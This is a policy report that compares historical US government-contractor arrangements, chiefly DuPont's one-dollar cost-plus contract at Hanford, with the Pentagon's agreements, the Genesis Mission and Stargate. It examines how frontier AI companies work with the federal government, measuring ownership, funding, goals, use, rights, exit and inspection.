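# Past US government-contractor arrangements as precedents for privately led AI development

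## What is being compared, and by what measures?

Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the United States. They raise money from investors and customers, own the models they train, and sell access to students, banks and the Department of Defense. The federal government buys from these companies, works with them on some of their research, and must approve some of their activities, but it did not pay for most of the work that went into their models.

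The United States has relied on private organisations for strategic technology before, but on different terms from those of AI development today. This report considers four earlier arrangements: DuPont's work on the atomic bomb, the federally funded research centers, Bell Labs inside the telephone monopoly, and the large defense contractors. The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, gets most of the attention. Yet its funding and ownership were close to the opposite of present practice, because the state paid for the work and owned both the plants and the product.

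Officials still invoke the Manhattan Project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all intellectual work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites that call as a sign that the government may seek greater control over AI development. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to use AI in science, and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Members of the administration also invoked the Apollo programme, as *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reported. Company leaders use nuclear precedents too. *The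 Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) mentions a 2023 proposal by Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI for an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The executive order invokes the urgency of the Manhattan Project but does not adopt its structure. Six of its provisions depend on money Congress has made available, and a closing clause applies the same condition to the whole order. Companies take part as partners, for instance through cooperative research agreements, and the Secretary of Energy must write policies on who will own and license the results. Nothing in the order transfers a company's models or data centers to the federal government.

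Hastings-Woodhouse describes the private lead in AI as a departure from nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where the state was more involved. Telecommunications fits that list only loosely, because a private company, AT&T, owned most of the American telephone network under public supervision. These earlier arrangements differed, which is a reason to look at several. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda that argues for an international halt to dangerous AI development, lists as open questions how private firms usually develop national security technology and what can be learned from past partnerships.

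### The four older arrangements

DuPont, a chemical company, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for the US Army. The government owned the site and covered the costs, and DuPont took a fee of one dollar.

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run organisation that does long-term research for a federal agency under special rules on access, independence and competition. The agency, known as the sponsor, sets the center's purpose, funds most of its work and periodically reviews whether it still needs the center. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, is now an FFRDC.

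Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, a regulated monopoly. The government let AT&T dominate the telephone market and in return supervised its prices, profits and obligations. Telephone subscribers paid for much of the research through their bills.

The large defense companies, such as Lockheed Martin, are prime contractors, which means that each contracts directly with the Pentagon for a whole system, such as a fighter aircraft, and manages the subcontractors who make the parts. Shareholders own these companies, but the US government is by far the largest buyer of their main weapons.

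The arrangements overlap. Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). AT&T, a telephone company, managed it until Lockheed Martin, an aircraft maker, took over in 1993.

### Getting work done outside the government

A government that does not want to do a job with its own staff can buy the result at an agreed price, or pay for the effort and carry the risk itself. It can also supply the facilities and hire a contractor to run them, or leave both the work and the investment to a private firm and regulate what the firm does.

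Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor promises a result for a set sum and keeps or loses the difference between that sum and its costs. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee agreed at the start. In an invented example, an agency wants a plant that both sides expect to cost $100 million, and the contractor is to earn $5 million. Construction goes badly and the plant costs $150 million. The table also shows a lucky outcome in which the plant costs $90 million.

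| Contract | Final cost of the plant | Agency pays | Contractor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $105 million | $150 million | $105 million | Loses $45 million |
| Fixed price of $105 million | $90 million | $105 million | Gains $15 million |
| Cost plus a fixed fee of $5 million | $150 million | $155 million | Gains $5 million |
| Cost plus a fixed fee of $5 million | $90 million | $95 million | Gains $5 million |

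The contractor pays for any overrun under the fixed-price contract, at least as long as it stays solvent, whereas the taxpayer pays under the cost-plus contract and the contractor earns the same $5 million whether it builds well or badly. The *Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rulebook for federal purchasing, says in the text effective March 2026 that this type of contract gives the contractor "only a minimum incentive to control costs". Agencies use it anyway because some work would otherwise be too risky for any contractor to accept. Research is the standard example, because nobody knows beforehand how much effort it will take. The FAR says agencies should normally choose another type for a major system once early studies have shown that the system is probably achievable and the government has reasonably firm goals and schedules.

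A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract can require either a finished product or a stated amount of effort over a stated period. In the effort version, the contractor earns its full fee by doing the agreed work satisfactorily, even if the research produces nothing useful. In the product version, if the money runs out before the job is done, the agency may require more work without raising the fee, provided it raises the estimated cost. So in the example, when the agency has spent $100 million and the plant is still unfinished, it can either keep paying or stop. A related type in the FAR's *Subpart 16.3*, the cost-plus-award-fee contract, makes part of the fee depend on the government's judgement of the contractor's performance. This gives the agency influence over the contractor's behaviour that a fixed fee does not.

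In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement, the state owns the site, buildings and equipment, and a company or university supplies the managers and staff. The University of California operated Los Alamos this way during World War II. A GOCO arrangement doesn't determine how the contractor is paid, so a GOCO contract can also be a cost-plus contract, as DuPont's was. When the contract ends, another operator can take over the plant.

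Regulation works differently because the state buys nothing. If a regulated telephone company spends $150 million on an exchange budgeted at $100 million, the regulator decides whether the company may recover the extra $50 million from subscribers through its prices or whether shareholders must bear the loss. An AI company that overspends on its own data center has no such regulator, so its investors bear the loss unless customers will pay more.

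### Seven measures

"A Manhattan Project for AI" can mean a large budget, a fast schedule, secrecy, state ownership or military command, and people who use the phrase rarely say which they mean. The comparison is easier to check when it is split into seven narrower questions.

1. Who owns the assets? At Hanford these were land, reactors and chemical plants. For an AI company they are chips, data centers and above all the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run.
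2. Who pays, and who bears the losses? The two can differ. A government may pay a modest price for a product while private investors absorb the cost of developing it. Losses include harm to outsiders, which the state sometimes takes over from the contractor through indemnification, a promise to bear the contractor's liability.
3. Who sets the goals? This covers what to build, by when, and when the result is good enough.
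4. Who decides on use? A company may build a thing and have no say over what happens to it afterwards. It may also sell the thing under a use restriction, a term that limits what the customer may do with it.
5. Who holds the inventions? Patents are one part of this. Data rights, the government's contractual rights to use, change and share technical data and software, are often worth more in practice, because without them an agency may be unable to repair or alter what it has bought.
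6. How can either side leave? Contracts expire, agencies cancel them, and companies decline to renew. What counts is what each party still has the day after.
7. Who inspects? An inspector needs access, enough technical knowledge to understand what he or she sees, and someone to report to who can act on it.

A party can have control by one measure and lack it by another. DuPont managed the Hanford works from day to day but did not own them or decide what became of the plutonium. AT&T owned its network but could not freely set the price of a call. A statement that "the government was in charge" is therefore usually true by some measures and false by others, and much of the argument over AI companies comes from treating one measure of control as if it were the only one.

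### Control and accountability

Several of the measures concern control, the power to direct or stop the work. Inspection leads instead to accountability, which Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is a person or body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Besides fines and dismissals, these can include bad publicity, a blocked decision, or a critical audit that a parliament then acts on.

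Publishing a safety report makes an AI company more transparent, which helps. On this definition, though, the company is accountable only if a particular body can question it about the report and attach consequences to its answers.

Busuioc's *Accountability, Control and Independence* (2009) shows that European Union agencies can be accountable to the European Parliament without being under its control. Agency directors appear at the Parliament's hearings, auditors examine the agencies' accounts, and the Parliament votes each year on whether to approve how they spent their budgets, but it does not direct their work. Busuioc regards this as the proper condition of an independent agency. Her interviews also showed that some agencies were less independent than their statutes suggested. The European Commission had one vote among many on a typical management board, but it could make clear in a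 preparatory meeting that it would not fund a project, and board members told her that this usually settled the matter.

Wartime Hanford is an example of control without accountability. The Army could direct the work or end it, but secrecy kept most members of Congress from knowing what the money they approved was for. Busuioc mentions this combination only in a footnote and considers it less worrying, since an agency under close control has little freedom left to misuse. That is a fair point about the agency, but the freedom a contractor lacks belongs to the department that gives it orders, and somebody has to be able to question that department. Tighter government control of an AI company would raise the same difficulty.

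Busuioc treats accountability as a form of control exercised after the fact. It is more useful here to separate accountability from control, because the body that directs a contractor is often not the one that later questions it, and sometimes only one of those bodies exists.

### What four cases can show

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and the weaknesses she reports also apply to these precedents. Nobody can test whether a different contract would have delayed the bomb or prevented it. A single case also leaves open which of its features mattered. Four cases help, but they are not a representative sample, because people remember them for lasting or for producing something famous, and arrangements that failed early are missing. All four are American, and one dates from a world war, when a company could hardly treat an Army request as an ordinary business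 offer.

The most important difference for this comparison is that none of the four older arrangements began with competing firms that already sold the same product to a large civilian market. DuPont had no other customers for plutonium. A maker of fighter aircraft cannot sell them to the public when the Pentagon cancels an order. AT&T comes closest because it depended on civilian subscribers, but it was a monopoly with regulated prices. Hatz notes that private industry dominates AI, whereas the state took control of nuclear technology early, and that critics of the nuclear analogy point to AI's uses across the whole economy. An AI company can sell much the same model to law firms and the military, so it keeps its civilian customers if it loses the military one. This makes the company less dependent on government money and weakens the government's hold over it.

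Hatz argues that older cases are useful despite such differences. They can supply concepts, show what is likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals thinkable, all without closely matching AI. Even a successful policy that would plainly not work for AI is instructive once one knows why. This argument is sound for those purposes, but it does not show that what worked at Hanford would work for a company that trains AI models. Showing that requires identifying the condition that made the older arrangement work, such as a sole customer or a state-owned plant, and checking whether it holds today. The check has to be repeated because AI changes so quickly that, according to Hatz, the most relevant analogy may shift faster than researchers can study it.

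## How does the US government work with AI companies now?

Since 2025 the federal government has worked with the leading AI companies in three main ways. The Pentagon pays companies to adapt their models for military use. In the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, companies give federal researchers computing time and access to models. Stargate, a data center venture by OpenAI and its partners, is privately funded, and the government has contributed mostly political support and faster permits.

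### The Pentagon's prototype agreements

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) describes a $200 million "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" under which OpenAI would develop prototypes for both combat and administrative work. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling. The office wanted "agentic" systems, in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself instead of answering one question at a time.

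Other transaction agreements are negotiated agreements exempt from most federal procurement rules. The name comes from their legal definition, which a 2017 provision in the U.S. Code gives as "transactions other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants". The GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, traces them to 1989, when Congress temporarily let the Pentagon's advanced research agency use them for research projects. Congress later made the power permanent, extended it to the whole Defense Department and widened it to cover prototypes and production.

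The Department of Defense makes prototype agreements under section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. Each project must be directly relevant to making military personnel more effective or improving military equipment. Above $500 million, the department's leadership must also find the work essential to critical national security objectives and inform Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The ceilings of the four AI agreements are well below that amount.

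The project must also meet at least one of four conditions, which the GAO sets out:

- A nontraditional defense contractor, meaning a firm that does not typically do business with the government, or a nonprofit research institution takes part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Industry shares the cost on specified terms.
- A senior procurement official approves the project because of exceptional circumstances.

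OpenAI entered its agreement as a nontraditional contractor, according to the federal award record that the data service HigherGov reproduces in *HQ08832590012*. The label has little to do with a company's size, since the GAO also applies it to Microsoft, to which the Pentagon committed $1.7 billion through such agreements in four years.

Once a project qualifies for an other transaction agreement, much of ordinary federal purchasing law no longer applies. A presentation by the Association of Corporate Counsel, ACC (2025), lists the exclusions, which include the FAR, the Competition in Contracting Act, the law on truthful cost data, and the Bayh-Dole Act, which sets default rules for inventions made with federal money. The agency and the company instead negotiate from what the GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". A software company therefore doesn't need to build an accounting system for a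 single customer. However, outsiders learn very little from knowing the type of agreement. They can look up many of the clauses in a FAR contract, but an other transaction agreement's terms on ownership, exit and inspection are whatever the two sides wrote down.

The Pentagon's commitments through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for programmes on the department's software track, and an executive order in April directed the department to prefer them more generally. They are an imperfect fit for commercial AI. The nonprofit research organisation MITRE notes in *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) that officials want to use them to buy commercial products, but the statutes still require research or a prototype. However, the legal definition of a prototype includes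 "a novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so a chatbot adapted to sort intelligence reports would seem to qualify.

The GAO warns that the same flexibility can weaken the government's view of a contractor's costs. Of 18 weapon programmes it examined, ten planned to move to standard contracts for production, and officials said one reason was to get better insight into costs. Under a fixed-amount agreement like OpenAI's, the company bears any overrun, so the Pentagon has less need to follow its spending but still can't easily tell whether the price is fair. Knowing this matters more after the prototype, because the Pentagon may award follow-on production without a new competition if the prototype succeeded and was awarded competitively. The award record lists OpenAI's agreement as competed.

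### The ceiling and the money

The $200 million figure is the most the Pentagon expected to spend under each agreement. The amount it has legally committed, or obligated, can be far smaller. At signing, it obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about one percent of the ceiling. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the four companies would compete for task orders, which are individual assignments under the agreement. A company that won none would get little of the $200 million.

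As of 31 March 2026, HigherGov still listed a total of about $2.0 million for OpenAI's award, although the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The record covers only one agreement, and money from classified budgets might not appear in it, so OpenAI may have earned more from the Pentagon. Even so, the small total makes the headline sum of $800 million for four companies a poor guide to actual spending. In an earlier case, the Army gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then cut the programme back after technical problems and delays.

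The small sums also show that the Pentagon did not take the main financial risk. Two million dollars pays for at most a small part of training a leading model. Investors and civilian customers had already paid for the models, and the Pentagon was buying adaptation, advice and access.

### What the released documents show

Until September 2026, the public knew about the agreements mostly from press releases. The Intercept then obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The heavily redacted documents cover the 2025 agreements with all four companies and some later amendments. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes arrangements that go well beyond selling software.

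All four agreements contain a section on sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the department's AI strategy. Google was also to report on how adversaries use AI. The companies' engineers and policy staff join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk or play through a simulated crisis.

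The companies must also forecast risks, including those of their own upcoming models, so that the department can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this creates a conflict of interest and that independent assessors would serve the public better. She also considers the forecasts so far thin on evidence and skewed towards risks that suit the companies, such as a supposed AI arms race. Her objection is strongest when a forecast leads to a decision to buy or deploy. The Pentagon would still want the companies' forecasts, since often nobody else has seen the next model, but it needs its own people to check them.

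These provisions make it less clear who sets the goals. The Pentagon chooses the tasks and decides what it will accept, but its suppliers help shape the strategy it follows when buying from them.

Later versions of the agreements also added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. An amendment of 27 February 2026 put OpenAI's models on classified networks and provided for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Its "System Oversight" section is entirely redacted. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

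A version labelled P00003 called for models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they seldom decline a request, but whether OpenAI accepted this passage is disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a separate document shows that OpenAI agreed to a version with that number on 6 February. OpenAI says that the passage comes from a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon removed it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed the document as the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said some days afterwards that it was not the final version. The Pentagon denies that the phrase is in any active contract with OpenAI. The passage is therefore good evidence of what Pentagon officials wanted, but weak evidence that OpenAI accepted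 it. The corresponding section of the 27 February amendment has the same heading, but its text is redacted.

### Rights in models and improvements

The Pentagon's rights in a model's weights, in its training data and in any version tuned for military work determine what the department can do with the model after a contract ends. In August 2025 the department issued guidance for its contracting officers, *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, which the lawyer Roland Trope examines closely in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. The guidance lists objectives a programme may have. They include retraining models on new data, letting the government or a third party modify them, moving them to other platforms, and keeping a system running without "vendor lock", which means dependence on one supplier because nobody else has the rights or the information to maintain the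 product. The guidance classes weights as "model data" and notes that such data determine whether the holder can retrain a model and change its behaviour.

The list also includes protecting privately developed technology and balancing rights against cost, so officers do not have to demand all the rights. The guidance also notes that a company may provide AI as a service. The model then stays on servers the company controls, and the Pentagon may have no direct access to it.

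Trope notes that the guidance tells officers what to secure "if the program will retrain models" but doesn't specify whether the company, the Pentagon or a rival contractor would do the retraining. This matters because a model supplied for aerial reconnaissance could be retrained to select targets for an armed drone. If the customer could retrain the model freely, a company's restriction to reconnaissance might be worthless. He expects that many AI companies would decline to bid on such terms. He infers this from the wording of a short document, and eight technology companies have since signed agreements for classified networks, though the terms are not public.

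Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of specialised data, raises a harder problem. If a company builds a general model with its investors' money and the Pentagon then pays to fine-tune it on maintenance records, nobody can separate the private contribution from the public one in the resulting weights, the numbers that make up the model. A commentary for defense contractors in the National Law Review points out that the government might claim all the weights were "developed under contract", and the regulations give no clear answer. Under an other transaction agreement, the ordinary statutes on technical data do not apply, so the government's rights depend on the terms the parties negotiate. The Intercept reports promises of access to the companies' best models and mentions no transfer of weights.

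The exit terms are just as hard to see, but there is some evidence from recent events. The Pentagon can stop placing orders, and a company can refuse an amendment and keep its models. Anthropic refused one in early 2026 over limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, and a federal judge overturned the designation in August.

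### The Genesis Mission

The Pentagon agreements resemble purchases, but in the Genesis Mission the companies are closer to donors, and the government supplies the laboratories, data and research questions. The executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of carrying out the programme and gives the president's science adviser general leadership. The programme centres on the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of supercomputers, scientific datasets, models and automated laboratories.

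The Genesis Mission builds on the Energy Department's national laboratories, which already have the supercomputers and experimental facilities. The order gave the Energy Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computing and 270 days to seek to demonstrate the platform on one of the challenges. The platform is to include specialised scientific models, so the government intends to train some models of its own. In August 2026 the department also invited applications to a Genesis Open Models Initiative, according to the programme's web page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

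Section 5(c) requires the Secretary to draft standard agreements for the partnerships on data use and model sharing, as well as cooperative research agreements, under which a federal laboratory and a company work on a project together. Partners must meet security rules and pass vetting before they can use the platform. The policies on ownership and licensing must also cover trade secrets, commercial use and discoveries from AI-directed experiments.

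In that last case, a company's model might propose a new alloy after training on data from a university, and robots at a national laboratory might make and test it. All three institutions would have contributed, but the order does not settle which of them owns the result. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *Launching the Genesis Mission*, tells businesses to expect detailed negotiations over ownership, model sharing and liability, along with some limits on the intellectual property they can keep.

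The Genesis Mission has grown faster than its budget. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported in late 2026 that about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion and industry about $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar help. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft in November proposed at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. The two figures cover different parts of the department, so they are not strictly comparable, but the draft clearly fell short of the request. The department was running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs the programme, told FedScoop that it was making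 good progress but that a lack of money was limiting its impact.

Eleven companies made most of the industry pledges at a White House event on 8 October 2026. MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, listed the amounts:

| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic | $150 million |
| Google | $150 million |
| AMP | $100 million |
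| Emerald AI | $100 million |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron | $50 million each |

Two chip makers account for $1.5 billion of the $2.4 billion. OpenAI's pledge equals the ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon agreement and is about a hundred times the amount the Pentagon obligated at signing. Anthropic pledged $150 million in the same year that the Pentagon tried to exclude it from defense contracts, so a company can be in a dispute with one department and still partner with another.

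These are pledges of tools and computing credits, and their dollar values may overstate what the companies give up. If a company prices a credit at its normal rates, providing the service costs it less than the stated sum. The gifts may also bring in business, because researchers who build their work around one supplier's tools may well keep paying for them later. Amazon's credits, for example, go to projects at eligible agencies and research partners and apply to contracts those bodies already have with the company.

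Public money also goes to companies. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that large teams needed a private partner to apply for a share of $293 million in Genesis funding. More companies than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits took part in the first 278 team awards. Companies supply the state with computing and models, but in the research grants resources flow both ways.

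Genesis puts the government in a stronger position on ownership and goals than the Pentagon has with its suppliers. The laboratories keep their machines and datasets if a company leaves, and the Energy Department chooses the problems. The government's position is weaker on funding. An agency that relies on donated computing has no assurance of getting more when the credits run out, and Congress has not yet agreed to provide what the department requested. For inspection, the order provides for a yearly report from the Secretary to the President, but no matching report to Congress.

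### Stargate and the federal "backstop"

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI, beginning with $100 billion. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi, were the other initial shareholders. The federal government took no share and announced no funding.

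The Stargate name soon covered sites with different owners and lenders. At the first, in Abilene, Texas, Oracle leases buildings constructed by the developer Crusoe and sells the computing power to OpenAI. In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites, which brought planned capacity to nearly seven gigawatts and planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years. Most of that capacity had not yet been built.

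The government helped in ways that cost it little. At Stargate's launch, Trump offered to use emergency powers to get the data centers electricity. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to open suitable federal land to them. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private AI data centers, including Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. None of this was specific to Stargate, and the Abilene site is on private land. Permits give the government some influence before construction begins, but little once a data center is running.

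In November 2025 a dispute broke out over whether the public should carry part of the financial risk. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could make it easier to finance the company's chips. A backstop is usually a loan guarantee, in which the Treasury promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. If a company with a full guarantee failed while owing $6 billion, taxpayers would cover whatever the lender could not recover from the company's assets. The lender would charge less interest because of the guarantee, and if the project succeeded, the profit would go to the company's owners.

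David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, answered the next day that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had several leading AI companies and if one failed, others would take its place. Friar withdrew the word, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. He said OpenAI had discussed guarantees for American chip factories with the government, but he treated those as a separate matter. In October OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers and servers. A tax credit also costs the public money, but unlike a guarantee, it does not make the Treasury liable for the company's debts.

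Sacks's answer depends on the government having several suppliers. At Hanford, the Army relied on one company to make plutonium and could not let it fail. With several suppliers, the government can let one go bankrupt, provided the damage does not spread to the lenders, chip makers and data center owners that the others also use. Stargate is financed through a chain of landlords, tenants and creditors, which suggests that such damage could spread.

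### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon similarly chose several suppliers when it moved AI onto its classified networks. It announced agreements with seven companies on 1 May 2026 and added Oracle a few hours later, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) reported. The first seven were SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic was not included. The group includes both model developers and companies that mainly sell chips or cloud computing, although the War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies".

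The companies may deploy their products for "lawful operational use" in two classified environments, which the Pentagon calls Impact Levels 6 and 7. The release also promises a design that "prevents AI vendor lock". Under the August 2025 guidance, protection against lock-in was to come from contractual rights to maintain and retrain a model. Having eight suppliers gives the Pentagon some of the same protection without owning any of the models, since it can switch to another company when one withdraws, raises its price or objects to a use. The protection is incomplete because a unit that has built its procedures around one model must test and adapt them again for another.

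The Pentagon did not publish the terms of its eight agreements. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense on 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked for their full text and any differences between them. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. The department had cited the 1.3 million people who had used its internal platform, GenAI.mil, as evidence that its use of AI was succeeding. Warren objected that this measured only the quantity of use. The figure does show that AI had spread well beyond prototypes before outsiders could read the terms of supply.

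The table includes the May 2026 agreements with the earlier Pentagon ones. Its last column describes Stargate as of the end of 2025.

| Measure | Pentagon agreements | Genesis Mission | Stargate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the assets? | The companies own their general models; rights in versions tuned for the military depend on unpublished terms | The state owns the laboratories' computers and data; the companies own the models they lend | Private companies own or lease the sites and equipment |
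| Who pays, and who bears the losses? | The Pentagon pays agreed sums; private investors financed the general models | Federal agencies and companies both contribute | Private investors and lenders; no federal guarantee |
| Who sets the goals? | The Pentagon, with advice from the companies | The Energy Department and the White House | OpenAI and its partners |
| Who decides on use? | The Pentagon, within the law and any unpublished limits in the contracts | Federal agencies, which also vet the users | OpenAI and its partners |
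| Who holds the inventions? | Negotiated case by case; mostly unpublished | Energy Department policies and individual agreements | The companies |
| How can either side leave? | The Pentagon can switch supplier; the companies keep their civilian customers | The laboratories keep their facilities; donated credits run out | Through private contracts; the government has no stake to sell |
| Who inspects? | The Pentagon; the oversight section of OpenAI's agreement is redacted | The Energy Department, which reports yearly to the President | Lenders, and ordinary regulators of building, power and the environment |

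## How did DuPont build and run Hanford for one dollar?

By 1942 DuPont was one of the largest and most experienced industrial companies in the United States. It had made explosives since 1802, had more recently invented nylon, and designed and built its own plants. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project that September, needed a company with this experience. Scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had a method for turning uranium into plutonium, which might work as a bomb explosive, but nobody had tried it on an industrial scale.

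Groves approached DuPont in stages, according to the Department of Energy's history *DuPont Company*. Within three weeks he had the company helping with a pilot plant for separating plutonium, though he did not tell it what the plant was for. On 31 October he asked it to take over all plutonium production. He said that no other company could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on DuPont's answer.

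### Why the company hesitated

DuPont sent some of its best engineers to Chicago to review the research. On 10 November its executives told Groves that regular production might be possible in 1945 if every assumption proved correct, but that the odds were poor. The company had never worked with radioactivity, and it was already short of technical staff.

The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, a joint statement by the government, the University of Chicago and DuPont, sets out what the company feared. The plan was to make plutonium in "piles", the term then used for nuclear reactors. Each pile was a block of graphite 36 feet high with about 1,500 aluminium tubes running through it. Uranium in the tubes would give off neutrons, the graphite would slow them down, and other uranium would absorb them, producing plutonium, a lot of heat and more neutrons. After three months the uranium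 would contain about one part plutonium in four thousand. Workers would then dissolve it in acid and separate out the plutonium by remote control, from behind seven feet of concrete.

In September 1943, with construction at Hanford under way, this research had produced about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium worldwide. Hanford was to make roughly a pound a day. A chemical company would normally go from the laboratory to a pilot plant and then to a first production unit, correcting its mistakes at each step. At Hanford, DuPont had to design the full-scale plant while it was still building the pilot plant.

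Failure could also kill people. Each pile needed about 30,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. If the flow stopped for a few seconds and the safety rods also failed, the water in the central tubes would start to boil within three seconds. The pile might then explode or burn and spread radioactive smoke over the surrounding area. The three parties agreed that "no precautions will guarantee safety", and the government chose a remote site partly for that reason.

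DuPont also worried about its reputation. It had made forty percent of the smokeless powder the Allies used in the First World War, and critics later called it one of the "merchants of death", companies accused of getting rich from the war. Work on a secret and enormously powerful weapon could easily revive that charge.

Groves overcame these doubts by invoking the President. Crawford Greenewalt, who ran DuPont's technical liaison with Chicago, says in a recollection kept by the Nuclear Museum that this appeal made the job "a question of patriotic duty". The company's directors had even less information than its engineers. Groves recalled, in an extract on the blog Isegoria, that when the directors met to consider the proposal, they were asked not to look at the papers lying face down in front of them.

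### The contract, term by term

Groves's first letter contract was dated 1 December 1942, one day before the Chicago scientists achieved the first controlled chain reaction. DuPont signed it on 21 December. The full contract followed on 6 November 1943, so DuPont spent most of the first year designing and building under the letter contract. The full contract left out the product, the site and the process. Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*, a guide to the company's papers, explains that a separate top secret letter specified them.

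The government agreed to repay all of DuPont's costs, including staff salaries. A fixed price would have made little sense, because DuPont had to estimate the cost before it had finished designing the plant or even studying the process. Every late revision to the physics would also have started an argument over who should pay. The parties agreed that speed, assurance of production and safety took priority over cost.

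DuPont received its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The company wanted no profit, but the contract had to include some fee "for purely legal reasons", Groves wrote in a passage of his memoir quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025). Taking only a dollar gave DuPont an answer to any later charge of war profiteering. The plant cost about $350 million, so a five percent fee, the rate in the earlier hypothetical cost-plus contract, would have been $17.5 million.

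Accounts differ on how DuPont got its dollar. Groves wrote that the government paid soon after Japan's surrender in 1945, and that auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term. In 1950, when DuPont took its next nuclear job, TIME reported that the government had paid only the month before because terminating the contract had taken so long. There may have been a payment, a refund and a later settlement, but neither account mentions all three.

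All patent rights went to the government. DuPont had asked for this because patents on atomic energy could have become worth much more than any fee. The government also wanted to control the whole field. A presidential directive had ordered control of the project through patents, according to the Manhattan District's *General Patents*, part of the Army's history of the work. DuPont therefore had no claim to royalties if atomic power became a civilian industry.

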